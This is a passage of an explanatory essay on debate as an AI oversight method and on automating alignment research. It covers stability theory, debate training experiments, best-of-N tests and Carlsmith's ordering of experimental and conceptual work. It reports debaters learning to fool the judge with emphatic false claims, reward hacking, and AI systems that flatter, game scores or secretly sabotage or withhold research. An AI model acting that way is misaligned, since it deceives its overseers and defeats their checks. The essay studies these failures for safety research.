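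One condition is that Alice can correctly answer every smaller question the argument raises. The other, called stability, limits how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the smaller claims. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a number that measures this sensitivity. An argument that needs all ten of its claims has a ρ of 10. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

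Bob can still defeat a dishonest Alice when these conditions fail, but he can also defeat an honest Alice whose only good argument is delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol provides no way to distinguish true delicate arguments from false ones.

The protocol may also take a lot of computation. Alice's known reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. If ρ is 4, this reward is about 0.004 at depth three and less than one four-millionth at depth ten. A reward that small would be hard to distinguish from noise in training. The theorem's limit on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so Alice can make only a few at a time.

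Unlike the earlier experiments, this theory gives researchers a failure criterion they can set in advance. If Alice's average reward stays below the known threshold, training hasn't worked. An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which made the main result wrong. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error.

### Tests of debate since then

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models to play Alice and Bob. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and a stronger model replaced the human judge. Training had almost no effect. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate his estimates were close to 50% even though he had the passage. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her smaller claims often had little to do with the claim she was defending.

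Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory, although they attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, as well as to the models' size. Their experiment can't separate these explanations well because it used shallow debates and models with one to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. If a model can't divide a claim sensibly, its debates are a poor test of whether dividing claims exposes dishonesty. The experiment also didn't measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

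The plan for future work starts with quick checks. Researchers would first check that the judge gives consistent answers, then see how well models divide claims without training, then train Bob alone. They would test obfuscated arguments last, even though these may be the riskiest part, because the results would mean little until the earlier parts work.

Google DeepMind had more success with a simpler form of debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a language model judges whether she is right. When the researchers trained Alice on the judge's verdicts without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy rose higher and then levelled off. In a summary of the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that debate closed about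 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. For example, if those two methods peaked at 60% and 80%, debate would reach 69%.

Bob also learned to fool the judge by writing in bold capitals and insisting that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In preliminary runs, Alice's accuracy collapsed unless the researchers limited the length of Bob's visible reply. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that this limit may also prevent some substantive criticism. These short debates don't keep dividing a claim into smaller ones, so they give no direct evidence about obfuscated arguments.

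Training models for debate is slow and expensive, but best-of-N sampling offers a cheaper partial test. It generates several answers and keeps the one that scores best, which imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* describes this as a way to de-risk training runs. Choosing the best of just ten answers raised accuracy by 20–40%, and was sometimes enough for models to start fooling the judge. A team can therefore find some bad debate rules before paying for a full training run, although others may fail only under stronger pressure.

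The experiments in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Where the debaters fooled the judge, adding rounds of debate reduced the problem. Improving both debaters worked about as well as improving one against a fixed critic, so most of the benefit seemed to come from having a critic at all. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat advice from a single AI system only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

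### When experiments become cheap

Debate began as an argument on paper and became testable as language models improved. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a similar distinction to decide which alignment research AI systems could safely take over first. He separates research that people can check by experiment or formal proof from what he calls conceptual research, which they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's theory of relativity, however original, wouldn't count as conceptual because it made predictions that others could test.

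Experimental alignment research includes measuring how often a model cheats or how its training affects its behaviour. Other alignment research includes identifying new threats and judging whether the overall case for a system's safety is sound. Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating the experimental work because people have a much better record of agreeing on which experimental work is good. Experiments on AI systems also run at computer speed, and many need less computing power than work on making the systems more capable. He notes that this advantage would shrink if researchers had to repeat the first and largest stage of training many times.

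The ratio rule implies that faster experiments could change which subproblem should come first, though Carlsmith doesn't make this calculation. Suppose a programme needs both an experimental result, with a 60% chance of success, and a conceptual result, with a 50% chance. If the experiments take 12 months and the conceptual work takes six, their ratios of time to chance of failure are 30 and 12, so the conceptual work should come first. If AI systems reduce the experiments to 1.2 months, the experiments' ratio falls to 3 and the order reverses.

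| Time needed for the experimental result | Expected months if experiments come first | Expected months if conceptual work comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15.6 | 12.0 |
| 4.8 months | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 1.2 months | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 1.2 months, plus 4 months of checking by people | 8.8 | 8.6 |

The last row shows why the speed of the experiments alone doesn't settle the order. If people need four months to decide whether they can trust the results, the ratio must include that time too, and the conceptual work should narrowly come first again. Evaluation is Carlsmith's main concern even when the AI systems have no hostile aims, because they may tell people what they want to hear or find a way to score well without doing the task. If every kind of research became faster by the same factor, the order wouldn't change.

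Carlsmith has a different reason for starting with experimental work: it could make conceptual work easier to check. In one experiment he proposes, physicists from other fields would use an AI system, with help from methods such as debate, to try to reach recent string theory results that the system hasn't seen. If they succeeded, people might be able to supervise research that they can't judge unaided. If even the best such methods proved weak, he would rely more on studying how AI systems behave and what happens inside them. He doesn't give a score that would separate the two outcomes.

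Experiments that took less time and labor would also make it easier to judge an approach as a whole, because researchers could test more versions of it. In the earlier example, where one in ten versions of a sound approach worked, one failure lowered the chance that the approach was sound only from 50% to 47%. Thirty independent failures would lower it to 4%. A human team could seldom run that many experiments, but a large group of AI systems might.

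The attempts would have to differ from one another, but copies of one AI system may share blind spots and try much the same thing thirty times. Carlsmith also considers systems that secretly work against their developers, which might sabotage research or withhold good work. A long series of failures from such systems could lead people to abandon an approach that works.
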